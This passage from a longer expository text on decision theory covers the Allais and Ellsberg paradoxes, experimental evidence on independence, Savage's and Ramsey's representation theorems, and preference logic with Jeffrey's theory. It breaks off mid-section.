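Allais devised a second problem, now called the common ratio problem. In the usual version, people choose first between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence again requires people to choose the same prize in both pairs. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the problem in 1979, 80% chose the sure $3,000 in the first pair, and 65% chose the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

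### How often people choose this way

The Allais pattern is real, but it depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The pattern appears mostly when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when participants see each gamble as a plain list of chances.

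In the results Blavatskyy and colleagues collected from the economist John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, 44% of participants showed the Allais pattern in the basic version and 7% showed the opposite pattern, choosing B and C. When Conlisk presented the same gambles in stages, the figures were 11% and 17%. In a small pilot with modest real prizes, 90% of participants made choices consistent with expected utility. In Allais's B, nearly all the probability taken from the middle prize goes to the top prize. When experimenters split it evenly between the top prize and nothing, the opposite pattern is usually more common. In one 2013 experiment, 44% of participants showed it and 4% showed the Allais pattern.

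Large prizes in these studies were nearly always hypothetical, so it was hard to tell whether their size or their being hypothetical mattered. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, separated the two by working with students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover prizes worth several months' income. The small-stakes prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, and the large-stakes prizes were a hundred times as large, with a top prize of about $400. Each person playing for real money made only one choice, so the evidence comes from comparing groups. Under expected utility, the safer option should be equally popular in both problems.

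| Stakes | Chose A over B | Chose C over D | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 10 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 31 |

Higher stakes made the violations more common, as Allais had expected. The gap equals the share of people with the Allais pattern minus the share with the opposite pattern. So if the students had faced both problems, at least roughly a quarter of them would have shown the Allais pattern at large real stakes.

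A gap between groups might still be due to random error. In the common ratio problem, dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If people make random errors of a constant size, they will choose the option with lower expected utility more often when the difference is smaller. For example, 90% might choose the sure sum and only 60% its scaled-down counterpart, even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence. This explanation works less well for Allais's original problem, where the difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs.

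To avoid the problem of noise, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for valuations. A participant might state what sure sum was as good as a gamble, and then what sum would make the two options equally good after the chances of winning in both were reduced by the same factor. Under expected utility the two sums should match, and the researchers found no systematic difference between them.

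Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise distorts valuations too, since the average valuations of risk-averse people whose utilities fluctuate can take almost any value. They prefer a stricter test of choices, which counts a violation only if at least half the participants favour one option in the first pair and most favour the opposite option in the second. Constant random errors can shrink a majority but not reverse it. Of 143 earlier common ratio experiments, 41% show the effect by this test and 7% show its reverse. Among the experiments from 2024, 10% show the effect and 10% show its reverse. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prizes and probabilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent who always distorts probabilities in the way that produces the effect, and found that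 only 383 of 3,645 possible problems would have revealed the effect.

A third approach is to ask the same person the same question many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice eleven times and recorded how long they took. Because people decide faster when they have a clear preference, the researchers inferred that a student preferred one option only if, for every time limit, the student had chosen it within that limit at least as often as the other. One student who picked the risky option six times out of eleven failed this test, so the researchers inferred no preference from those choices. The method identified a preference in about 90% of cases. All three common ratio problems showed the effect. In one, 61% preferred the riskier option when the chances were low and 9%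 when the alternative was certain. Two of the three problems modelled on Allais's original also showed it, though less strongly, and the third did not.

So neither noise nor a general preference for certainty explains the violations. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reexamined the 81 earlier experiments and found that the Allais pattern was 17 percentage points more common than its opposite in those that used Allais's own probabilities, but 3 points less common in the others. In their new experiment with 2,102 people, the Allais pattern appeared near the classic values and reversed when the gamble had a low chance of winning, such as 30%. Many participants also preferred a sure sum mixed with a small chance of a gamble to the sure sum alone, even when they would have chosen the sure sum over the gamble itself. Independence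 rules this out, as do most of the theories designed to explain the Allais pattern.

### Paying to remove an offer

Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that people should satisfy independence, and an argument of this kind can start from the Allais choices. Nora prefers D to C, and she prefers a sure $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She holds D, and the organiser will first announce whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and she may swap that chance for a sure $1 million.

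Nora can foresee that she will take the million if her ticket is among the first eleven, so keeping D with the offer attached amounts to having C. Since she prefers D to C, she will pay a small fee before the draw to have the organiser withdraw the offer. She ends up with D minus the fee, though she could have had D for nothing by declining to swap.

If Nora instead preferred the 10-in-11 chance to the sure million, a similar scheme would exploit her preference for A over B. She would hold A, foresee that she would swap it for B, and pay to prevent the swap.

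Nora could escape by resolving to decline the swap, but the earlier objections to resolute choice apply here too. The economist Mark Machina gave a more direct reply in 1989. The pump assumes that once Nora knows her ticket is among the first eleven, the other 89 tickets should no longer affect what she chooses. People who reject independence dispute this, and may think that a risk she has already run is still relevant. Gustafsson's argument for independence also relies on completeness and transitivity, so any doubts about his money pump for completeness also apply to this argument.

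### Caring about the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that rational people may violate independence. Judging a gamble by its average payoff makes sense for someone who plays it a thousand times, because the average is roughly what they will get per play, but someone who plays once gets a single outcome. Buchak thinks it is up to that person how much weight to give the worst outcome and how much to give the chance of doing better, just as it is up to them how much to value each outcome.

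In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. An agent who is cautious about risk might have r(p) = p², which gives little weight to unlikely improvements.

Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p².

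- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, since there is a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of the further step to $5 million.
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

This agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's subjects did. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D.

Buchak can also explain why tickets 12–100 matter even though they pay the same within each pair. When they pay a million, A guarantees a million, and B lacks that guarantee only because of ticket 1. When they pay nothing, neither gamble guarantees anything. On this view, evaluating a gamble ticket by ticket is a mistake, because its minimum and spread are properties of the whole gamble. Expected utility theory can accommodate a dislike of risk only through the curvature of the utility function, as it did with Ravi. If Ravi has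 r(p) = p², his indifference at 60% means that u(40) is 0.36, and the measuring procedure gave the wrong answer.

Her theory does not make Nora immune to the money pump. A person who weights chances this way must either be resolute or sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices. I don't think the money pump alone can settle whether that is worse than ignoring the worst case, and many decision theorists still accept independence.

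### Outcomes too bad to risk

Continuity is less disputed, but a well-known example challenges it. Let A be two euros, B one euro and C death. Continuity requires that, for some small enough chance of death above zero, a person prefers a gamble between two euros and death to one euro for sure. Many people's first reaction is that no chance of dying is worth an extra euro.

People cross busy roads to save about one euro, which suggests that they do accept a small risk of death for a small gain. In a gamble that pays two euros but carries a chance of death, that chance can be as small as one likes, far below the risk of sitting at home. Suppose one euro has utility 0, two euros 1 and death −M. The gamble is then better than a certain euro whenever the chance of death is below 1/(1 + M), which is slightly less than one in a trillion if M is a trillion. Continuity requires only that M be finite.

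A person who really would refuse at any odds ranks gambles lexicographically, as the regulator ranked machines. They compare the chance of death first and use money only to break ties. This ranking is strange, but it is hard to show that it is incoherent. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, but for continuity he has only what he describes as almost a money-pump argument. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity the remaining axioms still lead to expected utilities, except that each lottery may need a list of them, which the agent compares in order of priority.

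## Preferences between acts with uncertain results

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers agents who know the probabilities of the outcomes, but people usually have to choose without knowing them. Whether Ana carries an umbrella, for example, depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed that if her preferences are consistent enough, one can derive numbers for both from them.

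### States, outcomes and acts

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, describes a decision in terms of three things:

- A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant.
- An outcome (Savage says "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person.
- An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, still unbroken, that may be rotten.

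| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two. If a ruined omelette would force a further choice about breakfast, each act becomes a plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Taken to its extreme, this method would require everyone to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". In practice people analyse a "small world" that ignores most distinctions, and Savage admitted he could not give general rules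 for choosing one.

### Two bets on rain

Suppose Ana can choose between a bet that pays 50 euros if it rains on Saturday and one that pays 50 euros if it rains on Sunday. Since the prize is the same, the natural explanation for preferring the first bet is that she thinks rain is more likely on Saturday. Savage used such preferences to define one event as more probable than another, for a given person, if that person would rather bet on it for the same prize.

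We can use further comparisons to turn the order into numerical probabilities. Suppose one ticket is drawn from a hundred, and Ana does not care which ticket carries her prize. By the definition, she considers the tickets equally probable, so each has a probability of 1/100. If she is indifferent between staking the 50 euros on rain on Saturday and staking it on the first 30 tickets, her probability of rain is 0.3.

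The older way to measure a person's belief was to find the worst odds at which they would bet. Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, calls this method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra euro matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but then people may not bother to think. Ana's two bets largely avoid these problems because they offer the same sum and the same excitement.

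### How Ramsey separated belief from desire

Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, since people often have no feeling about the things they are surest of.

Ramsey imagined being unsure of the way at a crossroads, taking the road he thought more likely to be right, and seeing someone across the fields who would know. The more confident a traveller is, the less far they will walk to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 units more than reaching the wrong one, and that the longest detour the traveller would accept is as bad as losing 2 units. Asking removes the risk of losing 10 units, so 10 times the probability that the road is wrong must equal 2. The traveller therefore believes to degree 0.8 that the road is right.

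This calculation uses utilities that someone has already measured. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* describes the general difficulty as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey solved this by starting with one belief that he could identify without knowing any utilities.

1. Find a proposition N whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself, perhaps that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers A to B, but is indifferent between "A if N, otherwise B" and "B if N, otherwise A". Then she believes N to degree 1/2.
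2. Use N to compare utilities. If she is indifferent between "A if N, otherwise D" and "B if N, otherwise C", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. Enough comparisons like this give a utility scale with an arbitrary zero and unit.
3. Use the scale to measure other beliefs. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, and she is indifferent between B for certain and "A if it rains, otherwise C". Her degree of belief in rain is then 0.4, because 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

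Ramsey called propositions like N "ethically neutral". His axioms assume that the agent believes at least one such proposition to degree 1/2, although a superstitious person might care about every coin toss. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) offers a new theorem that doesn't require ethically neutral propositions.

### Savage's axioms and theorem

Savage started from bets instead, and derived the probabilities before the utilities. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, restates most of his axioms in modern notation. In words, they are:

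- Ordering: the agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- Constant value: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event that she does not treat as impossible.
- Constant likelihood: which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
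- Non-triviality: she prefers some outcome to some other.
- Small events: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse her preference.

The sure-thing principle is named after one of its consequences. Suppose someone would rather read than jog if it is cloudy, and would also rather read if it is clear. A plan to jog whatever the weather improves if reading replaces jogging on cloudy days, and improves again if reading replaces it on clear days too. By transitivity, the person therefore prefers reading to jogging without needing to know the weather. The principle plays the same role here as independence did for lotteries, and people with the Allais preferences violate it when they let the shared tickets affect their choice.

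Mayo-Wilson proves that the first five axioms produce a well-behaved order of likelihood. For example, if neither of two events overlaps with a third, adding the third to both does not change which is likelier. The sixth axiom supplies events as finely divided as the hundred tickets, so the order can be expressed in numbers.

Savage's theorem concerns acts with finitely many possible outcomes (a seventh axiom extends it to the rest). If act f yields outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in E₂ and so on, its expected utility is

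p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ).

If an agent satisfies the axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, together with a utility function u, such that she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when f's expected utility, calculated with p and u, is at least as high as g's. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Savage's version requires infinitely many states, but Faruk Gul proved a similar result for finitely many in 1992.

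### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people violate the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bet 2 | Nothing | $100 | Nothing |
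| Bet 3 | $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| Bet 4 | Nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Suppose such a person has a probability for each colour and maximises expected utility. Since they prefer $100 to nothing, they prefer whichever bet has the higher probability of winning.

- If bet 1 ≻ bet 2, then p(red) > p(black).
- If bet 4 ≻ bet 3, then p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) > p(red).

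No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Suspicion of the organiser does not remove the conflict, because a person who thinks the urn contains hardly any black balls should prefer bet 3 as well as bet 1. Buchak's theory does not remove it either if the agent has a single probability for each colour, because it also ranks a higher chance of a prize above a lower chance of the same prize.

The preferred bets have known chances of winning, 30 in 90 for bet 1 and 60 in 90 for bet 4. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person with these preferences considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by whichever is worst for that bet. The lowest chances of winning bets 1 to 4 are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so this rule gives the common preferences. On this account, the person has no single degree of belief that the ball is black.

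A defender of Savage can point out that both bets in a pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. The person's choice should therefore depend only on what happens if the ball is red or black, and in those cases bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. This argument is persuasive if one evaluates bets colour by colour. But the yellow balls matter to anyone who wants to know their chances of winning, because only the combined number of black and yellow balls is known.

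### When an outcome's value depends on the state

A person can satisfy every axiom and still have beliefs that differ from the probabilities in the theorem. The inference from Ana's bets assumed that 50 euros is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather. If the prize were instead an umbrella that she had to carry all day, she might prefer to bet on rain even if she thought dry weather was more likely, because the umbrella would be a nuisance in dry weather.

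Ana prefers having the umbrella if it rains and not having it if it doesn't, which clearly violates the axiom of constant value. Savage would describe her outcomes differently, because he thought of outcomes as states of the person rather than of the world. An outcome such as "staying dry with nothing to carry" may be equally welcome whatever the weather.

Life insurance is a harder case. Ida is leaving on an expedition and thinks she has a one-in-five chance of dying. Money would matter four times as much to her if she died and it went to her children as it would if she came home and could spend it herself. She can have 1,000 euros paid if she dies or 1,000 euros paid if she lives.

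| | Ida dies | Ida lives |
|---|---|---|
| Her degree of belief | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| How much money matters | 4 | 1 |
| The two multiplied | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Savage's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ida is indifferent between the two bets, so by Savage's definition she considers death as likely as survival, although she doesn't. None of her preferences between acts that pay money would reveal the error, because she makes the same choices as someone who thought death and survival equally likely and valued money the same in both cases. She also prefers more money to less in both cases, as the axiom of constant value requires.

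*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general method, which goes back to work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990. Any other probability function c can replace p if it gives a positive probability to every state to which p does, and if each outcome's utility in state s is multiplied by p(s)/c(s). The new utilities exactly cancel the change in the probabilities, so every act keeps its expected utility. Savage's probability function is unique only if an outcome's utility must be the same in every state.

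Asking Ida what she thinks her chances are would presumably reveal her opinion. But Savage wanted to avoid such questions, and he found appeals to introspection "especially objectionable" even for distinguishing preference from indifference.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage would fix Ana's case by describing the outcomes more fully, but doing the same in Ida's case, with outcomes such as "Ida dies and her children inherit 1,000 euros", raises a difficulty. Savage's agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that yields this outcome in every state, even those in which Ida comes home.

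The cook example has the same problem, because six outcomes and two states give 36 functions, and only three of them are things the cook can do. One of the others yields "no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed" whether or not the sixth egg is good. Savage cannot leave such acts out, because he ranks two outcomes by comparing the act that always yields one with the act that always yields the other.

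People can have preferences about impossible things, such as which of two fairy-tale wishes they would rather have granted. But Savage loosely explained preferring f to g as choosing f if required to decide between them, and it is unclear what this means for an act that could not exist. Describing outcomes more fully makes it safer to assume that their value is constant, but it also makes more of the acts impossible.

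### What a representation shows about a mind

Suppose that Ana's preferences satisfy all the axioms. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two ways of interpreting the resulting probabilities and utilities. Philosophers typically take them to be psychologically real, while the behaviouristic interpretation treats them only as a representation of her preferences.

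Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) showed that an agent with perfectly orderly preferences need not have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Suppose each of Ana's probabilities p is replaced with 9p + 1, so that her 0.3 for rain becomes 3.7 and her 0.7 for dry weather becomes 7.3. To evaluate an act, she multiplies each outcome's utility by the new number, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. An act with a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise scores 37 − 10 = 27, which is nine times its expected utility of 3. Every other act also scores nine times its expected utility, so her preferences are the same. But the new numbers break the laws of probability, because those for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while the number for a certainty is 10.

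One might reply that 3.7 and 0.3 describe the same belief on different scales. Zynda thought that anyone who says so must count as real only what all the possible scales share, which he took to be the order of Ana's beliefs from less to more confident. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that if only this order is real, it makes no sense to call Ana much more confident of one thing than of another, or more confident of rain than Ravi is.

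*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* avoids this conclusion by comparing beliefs with lengths. One could record lengths of 2 and 3 metres as 10² and 10³ instead of 2 and 3. To find the length of the two laid end to end, one would then multiply instead of adding, getting 10⁵. Both systems contain the same information, including that one length is one and a half times the other, although their numbers share little besides their order. Zynda's numbers likewise come with a new rule for combining them with utilities, and together they describe the same mind as before.

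That seems right about Zynda's example, but it doesn't help with Ida. Her degrees of belief are 1/5 and 4/5, while Savage's probabilities for her are 1/2 and 1/2, so the two descriptions don't even order the possibilities the same way. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts that they describe different minds with the same preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg question the whole step from preferences to beliefs. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he still prefers to keep her safe, and does. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow.

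Ramsey could reply that this is impossible, since a belief on which Holmes would never act is not a belief. This reply is stronger the longer the condition lasts. If Holmes protected Adler for thirty years, it would be odd to insist that he wanted her harmed. Meacham and Weisberg answer that ruling the case out requires a psychological claim that is not part of the theorem. They also doubt that claim, because beliefs are connected with fear, anger and memory as well as with choice. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

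They then ask what sort of claim could connect the theorem with real minds. Experiments on Allais's gambles and others like them count against the claim that people actually have the probabilities and utilities in the theorem. A weaker claim is that people come close to having them, but other theories of choice describe people more accurately. There is hardly any evidence for or against claims about what people would believe if they satisfied the axioms. One can instead define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns, but then people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief.

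This is a strong case against treating the theorem as an account of what belief is, but a weaker one against using bets as evidence of belief. A researcher who knows that 50 euros means about the same to Ana in all weathers can still learn something from her choice between Saturday and Sunday. Elliott (2015), in *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, defends an important role for such theorems in characterising beliefs and desires. But Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, finds significant difficulties with Savage-style theorems in particular, and traces them to the question of whether people can have degrees of belief about what they will do while still deciding.

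Some philosophers instead use the theorems to argue that people ought to have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. They claim that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences do so can be represented as having such beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this shows only that people ought to be representable in this way. Their example is Jones, who would get the most expected utility from drinking a fine whisky but prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some consistent puritan, he has broken none of the axioms.

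David Christensen tried to close this gap by adding the norm that a person who is more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many sets of numbers satisfy this norm without being probabilities. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8 and keeps them in order. But if the comparison with lengths is right, such numbers may represent the same beliefs on an unusual scale, and the objection would then weaken Christensen's argument less than it seems to.

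Ramsey never claimed that his psychology was accurate. In 1926 he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which people can still use profitably even though they know it is false. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

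## Preferences between propositions

Suppose Ana says that she prefers having a dog to having a cat. Her ways of getting to work excluded one another, but she can have a dog and a cat at the same time, and her statement doesn't settle how she ranks having both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things she might mean:

- She prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog.
- She already has a cat, and prefers having both to having only the cat.
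- She already has a dog, and prefers having only the dog to having both.

Someone who welcomes any animal but likes dogs best could have the first two preferences and lack the third.

Ana could avoid the ambiguity by ranking complete combinations, but ten yes-or-no matters allow 1,024 of them, and people usually state preferences about one or two matters at a time. Preference logic studies the logical relations between such preferences. Its objects are propositions, and p ≻ q means that the agent prefers p being true to q being true. Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright proposed the first complete systems in 1957 and 1963, respectively.

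### Other things equal

Von Wright explained such preferences by the changes an agent would rather see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), by Fenrong Liu and Leon van der Torre, lists his four cases. For Ana they are:

| What Ana has now | What she would rather do |
|---|---|
| A dog and a cat | Lose the cat than lose the dog |
| Only a dog | Keep the dog than exchange it for a cat |
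| Only a cat | Exchange the cat for a dog than keep it |
| Neither | Get only a dog than get only a cat |

Each row compares ending up with only a dog to ending up with only a cat, so on this reading her statement means she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog.

Von Wright also required everything else to stay the same. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate this with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The two preferences are consistent because the second comparison also changes the boots. For the first preference to hold, the person must prefer the raincoat to the umbrella both when each comes with boots and when neither does.

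Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, requires a preference for one proposition over another to hold between any two possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that differ only in those propositions. A drinker who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish therefore has no preference between red and white. Von Wright accepted that such preferences don't form a single order from best to worst, and blamed much of the confusion in the subject on people who had missed this. One can instead read the drinker's "I prefer red" as holding when other things are normal, and treat eating fish as abnormal. But as van Benthem and colleagues point out, the logic doesn't determine which conditions are normal.

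Often other things can't stay equal. Ana can't have a dog instead of a cat and keep the rest of her life unchanged, because a dog needs walking. Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* derives ceteris paribus preferences from a ranking of more complete alternatives, using a rule that selects which pairs to compare, and suggests basing the rule on similarity. Ana would then compare lives that are as alike as possible apart from the animal, though she would still have to decide which similarities count.

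Computer scientists use a more flexible format, the conditional preference network, in which a preference about one thing may depend on another. Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish, red wine to white with meat, and white to red with fish. Comparing meals that differ in only one item gives a complete ranking: meat with red ≻ meat with white ≻ fish with white ≻ fish with red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions uses in recommendation systems and product configuration.

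### Three proposed laws

Logicians have proposed many laws for these preferences. Three of the main ones are:

- Expansion: p ≻ q if and only if "p without q" ≻ "q without p".
- Contraposition: if p ≻ q, then not-q ≻ not-p.
- Interpolation: if p ≽ q, then p ≽ "p or q" ≽ q.

Expansion fits Ana's statement about dogs and cats, but it fits less well when one proposition implies the other. Ana prefers having a well-behaved dog to having a dog, and she can't have the first without the second. Expansion would turn this sensible preference into a comparison between something impossible and having a badly behaved dog.

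Van Benthem and colleagues find that expansion holds in only one direction in their logic, and see no role for it as a general law. In that logic, p ≻ q requires every world where p is true to be better than every world where q is true, as long as the two worlds match in other respects. If p and q can both be true in one world, p ≻ q would require that world to be better than itself, so Ana can't prefer having a dog to having a cat if it is possible to have both. Expansion avoids this strange result.

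Contraposition follows from expansion. "Not-q without not-p" is "p without q", and "not-p without not-q" is "q without p", so expansion gives p ≻ q and not-q ≻ not-p the same meaning. Halldén derived contraposition in one of his two systems. In the other, where comparisons could not contain "and" or "or", he adopted it as a postulate. Contraposition seems right for Ana, who would rather be without a cat than without a dog.

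Contraposition seems wrong for Ravi, who is waiting for a flight. He would rather have an upgrade than his ordinary seat, so the principle implies that he should prefer having no ordinary seat to having no upgrade. But if the airline might cancel the flight, the news that he has no ordinary seat would alarm him, while he already expects to have no upgrade.

Interpolation is plausible if a shelter will give Ana one animal and she doesn't know which. "A dog or a cat" then seems better than a cat and worse than a dog. Von Wright accepted a stronger principle, distribution. Under this principle, anyone who prefers flying to "taking a bus or a train" also prefers flying to taking a bus and to taking a train. Ravi is a counterexample to this too, because he prefers his ordinary seat to "an upgrade or a cancellation" but not to an upgrade.

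### Ranking worlds first

Part of the trouble is that "prefer" can mean several things when each proposition could be true in many ways. According to Jiang and Naumov, logicians at first relied on intuition, and later it became common to start from a formal account of what the statements mean. They now typically rank possible worlds, and then need a rule for turning that ranking into a ranking of propositions. Two such rules are:

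- p ≻ q if every p-world is better than every q-world.
- p ≻ q if for every q-world there is a better p-world.

Ravi has no ordinary seat if he gets an upgrade or the airline cancels the flight, and no upgrade if he gets his ordinary seat or the airline cancels the flight. He prefers neither proposition to the other under the first rule, because the flight might be cancelled either way. Under the second rule, he prefers having no ordinary seat to having no upgrade, because an upgrade is better than anything that could happen without one. Neither rule depends on how likely a cancellation is.

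According to the 2025 encyclopedia entry, many of the proposed laws remain unsettled. Much of the work of the last two decades instead concerns the reasons behind preferences. Von Wright had earlier distinguished preferring claret to hock for one's health from simply liking the taste better. In a typical recent model, Alice ranks houses lexicographically, as the regulator ranked machines. She compares the houses first by cost, then by quality, then by neighbourhood.

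### Jeffrey's averages

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, adds probabilities. Each proposition has a probability P and a value V. If p and q can't both be true,

V(p or q) = [P(p)V(p) + P(q)V(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)].

A proposition's value is therefore the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. An agent prefers p to q if V(p) is greater than V(q). Suppose Ravi's numbers are as follows.

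| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 0.1 | 2 |
| Ordinary seat | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cancelled flight | 0.1 | −10 |

- V(no ordinary seat) = (0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −4.
- V(no upgrade) = (0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.9 ≈ −0.22.

Ravi prefers an upgrade to his ordinary seat, but he also prefers having no upgrade to having no ordinary seat, so contraposition fails. A defender of the law can reply that other things aren't equal, because losing the ordinary seat makes a cancellation much more likely. That is true, but an agent who wants to take everything into account needs to consider such effects.

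The other two laws can fail when both propositions may be true. Suppose Ana doesn't know which animals she will end up with.

| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only a dog | 0.4 | 2 |
| Only a cat | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 6 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 |

- V(dog) = (0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.5 = 2.8.
- V(cat) = (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.2 = 3.5.
- V(dog or cat) = (0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.6 = 2.5.

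Suppose someone prefers having only a dog to having only a cat. She still prefers having a cat to having a dog, because she is more likely to have both animals if she has a cat than if she has a dog. This violates expansion. She also ranks "a dog or a cat" below each of these two options, which violates interpolation. If p and q can't both be true, however, the value of "p or q" is an average of their values and must lie between them.

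That restricted form of interpolation is one of the conditions of the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) states and interprets. Another condition allows probabilities to be compared. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is worse and incompatible with both. The more probable A is, the closer "A or C" is in value to A. So if the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally probable. The condition requires that if this indifference holds for one such C, it holds for all of them.

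### Jeffrey's theory compared with Savage's

Jeffrey's agents rank only propositions, including propositions about their own actions, so they never have to rank the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires.

Jeffrey's theory also handles states that depend on acts. A student may prefer a party to studying, whether she passes or fails. If she treated passing and failing as states independent of her choice, she would always choose the party. Jeffrey's formula instead uses the probability of passing given each act. For example, the party is worth 4.4 if passing is then worth 10, failing is worth 2 and her chance of passing is 30%. Studying is worth 7.2 if passing is then worth 8, failing is worth 0 and her chance of passing is 90%. Savage's theory can give the same answer, but only if she finds states that don't depend on what she does.

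One cost is that preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities. Take two people facing the same three possible results.
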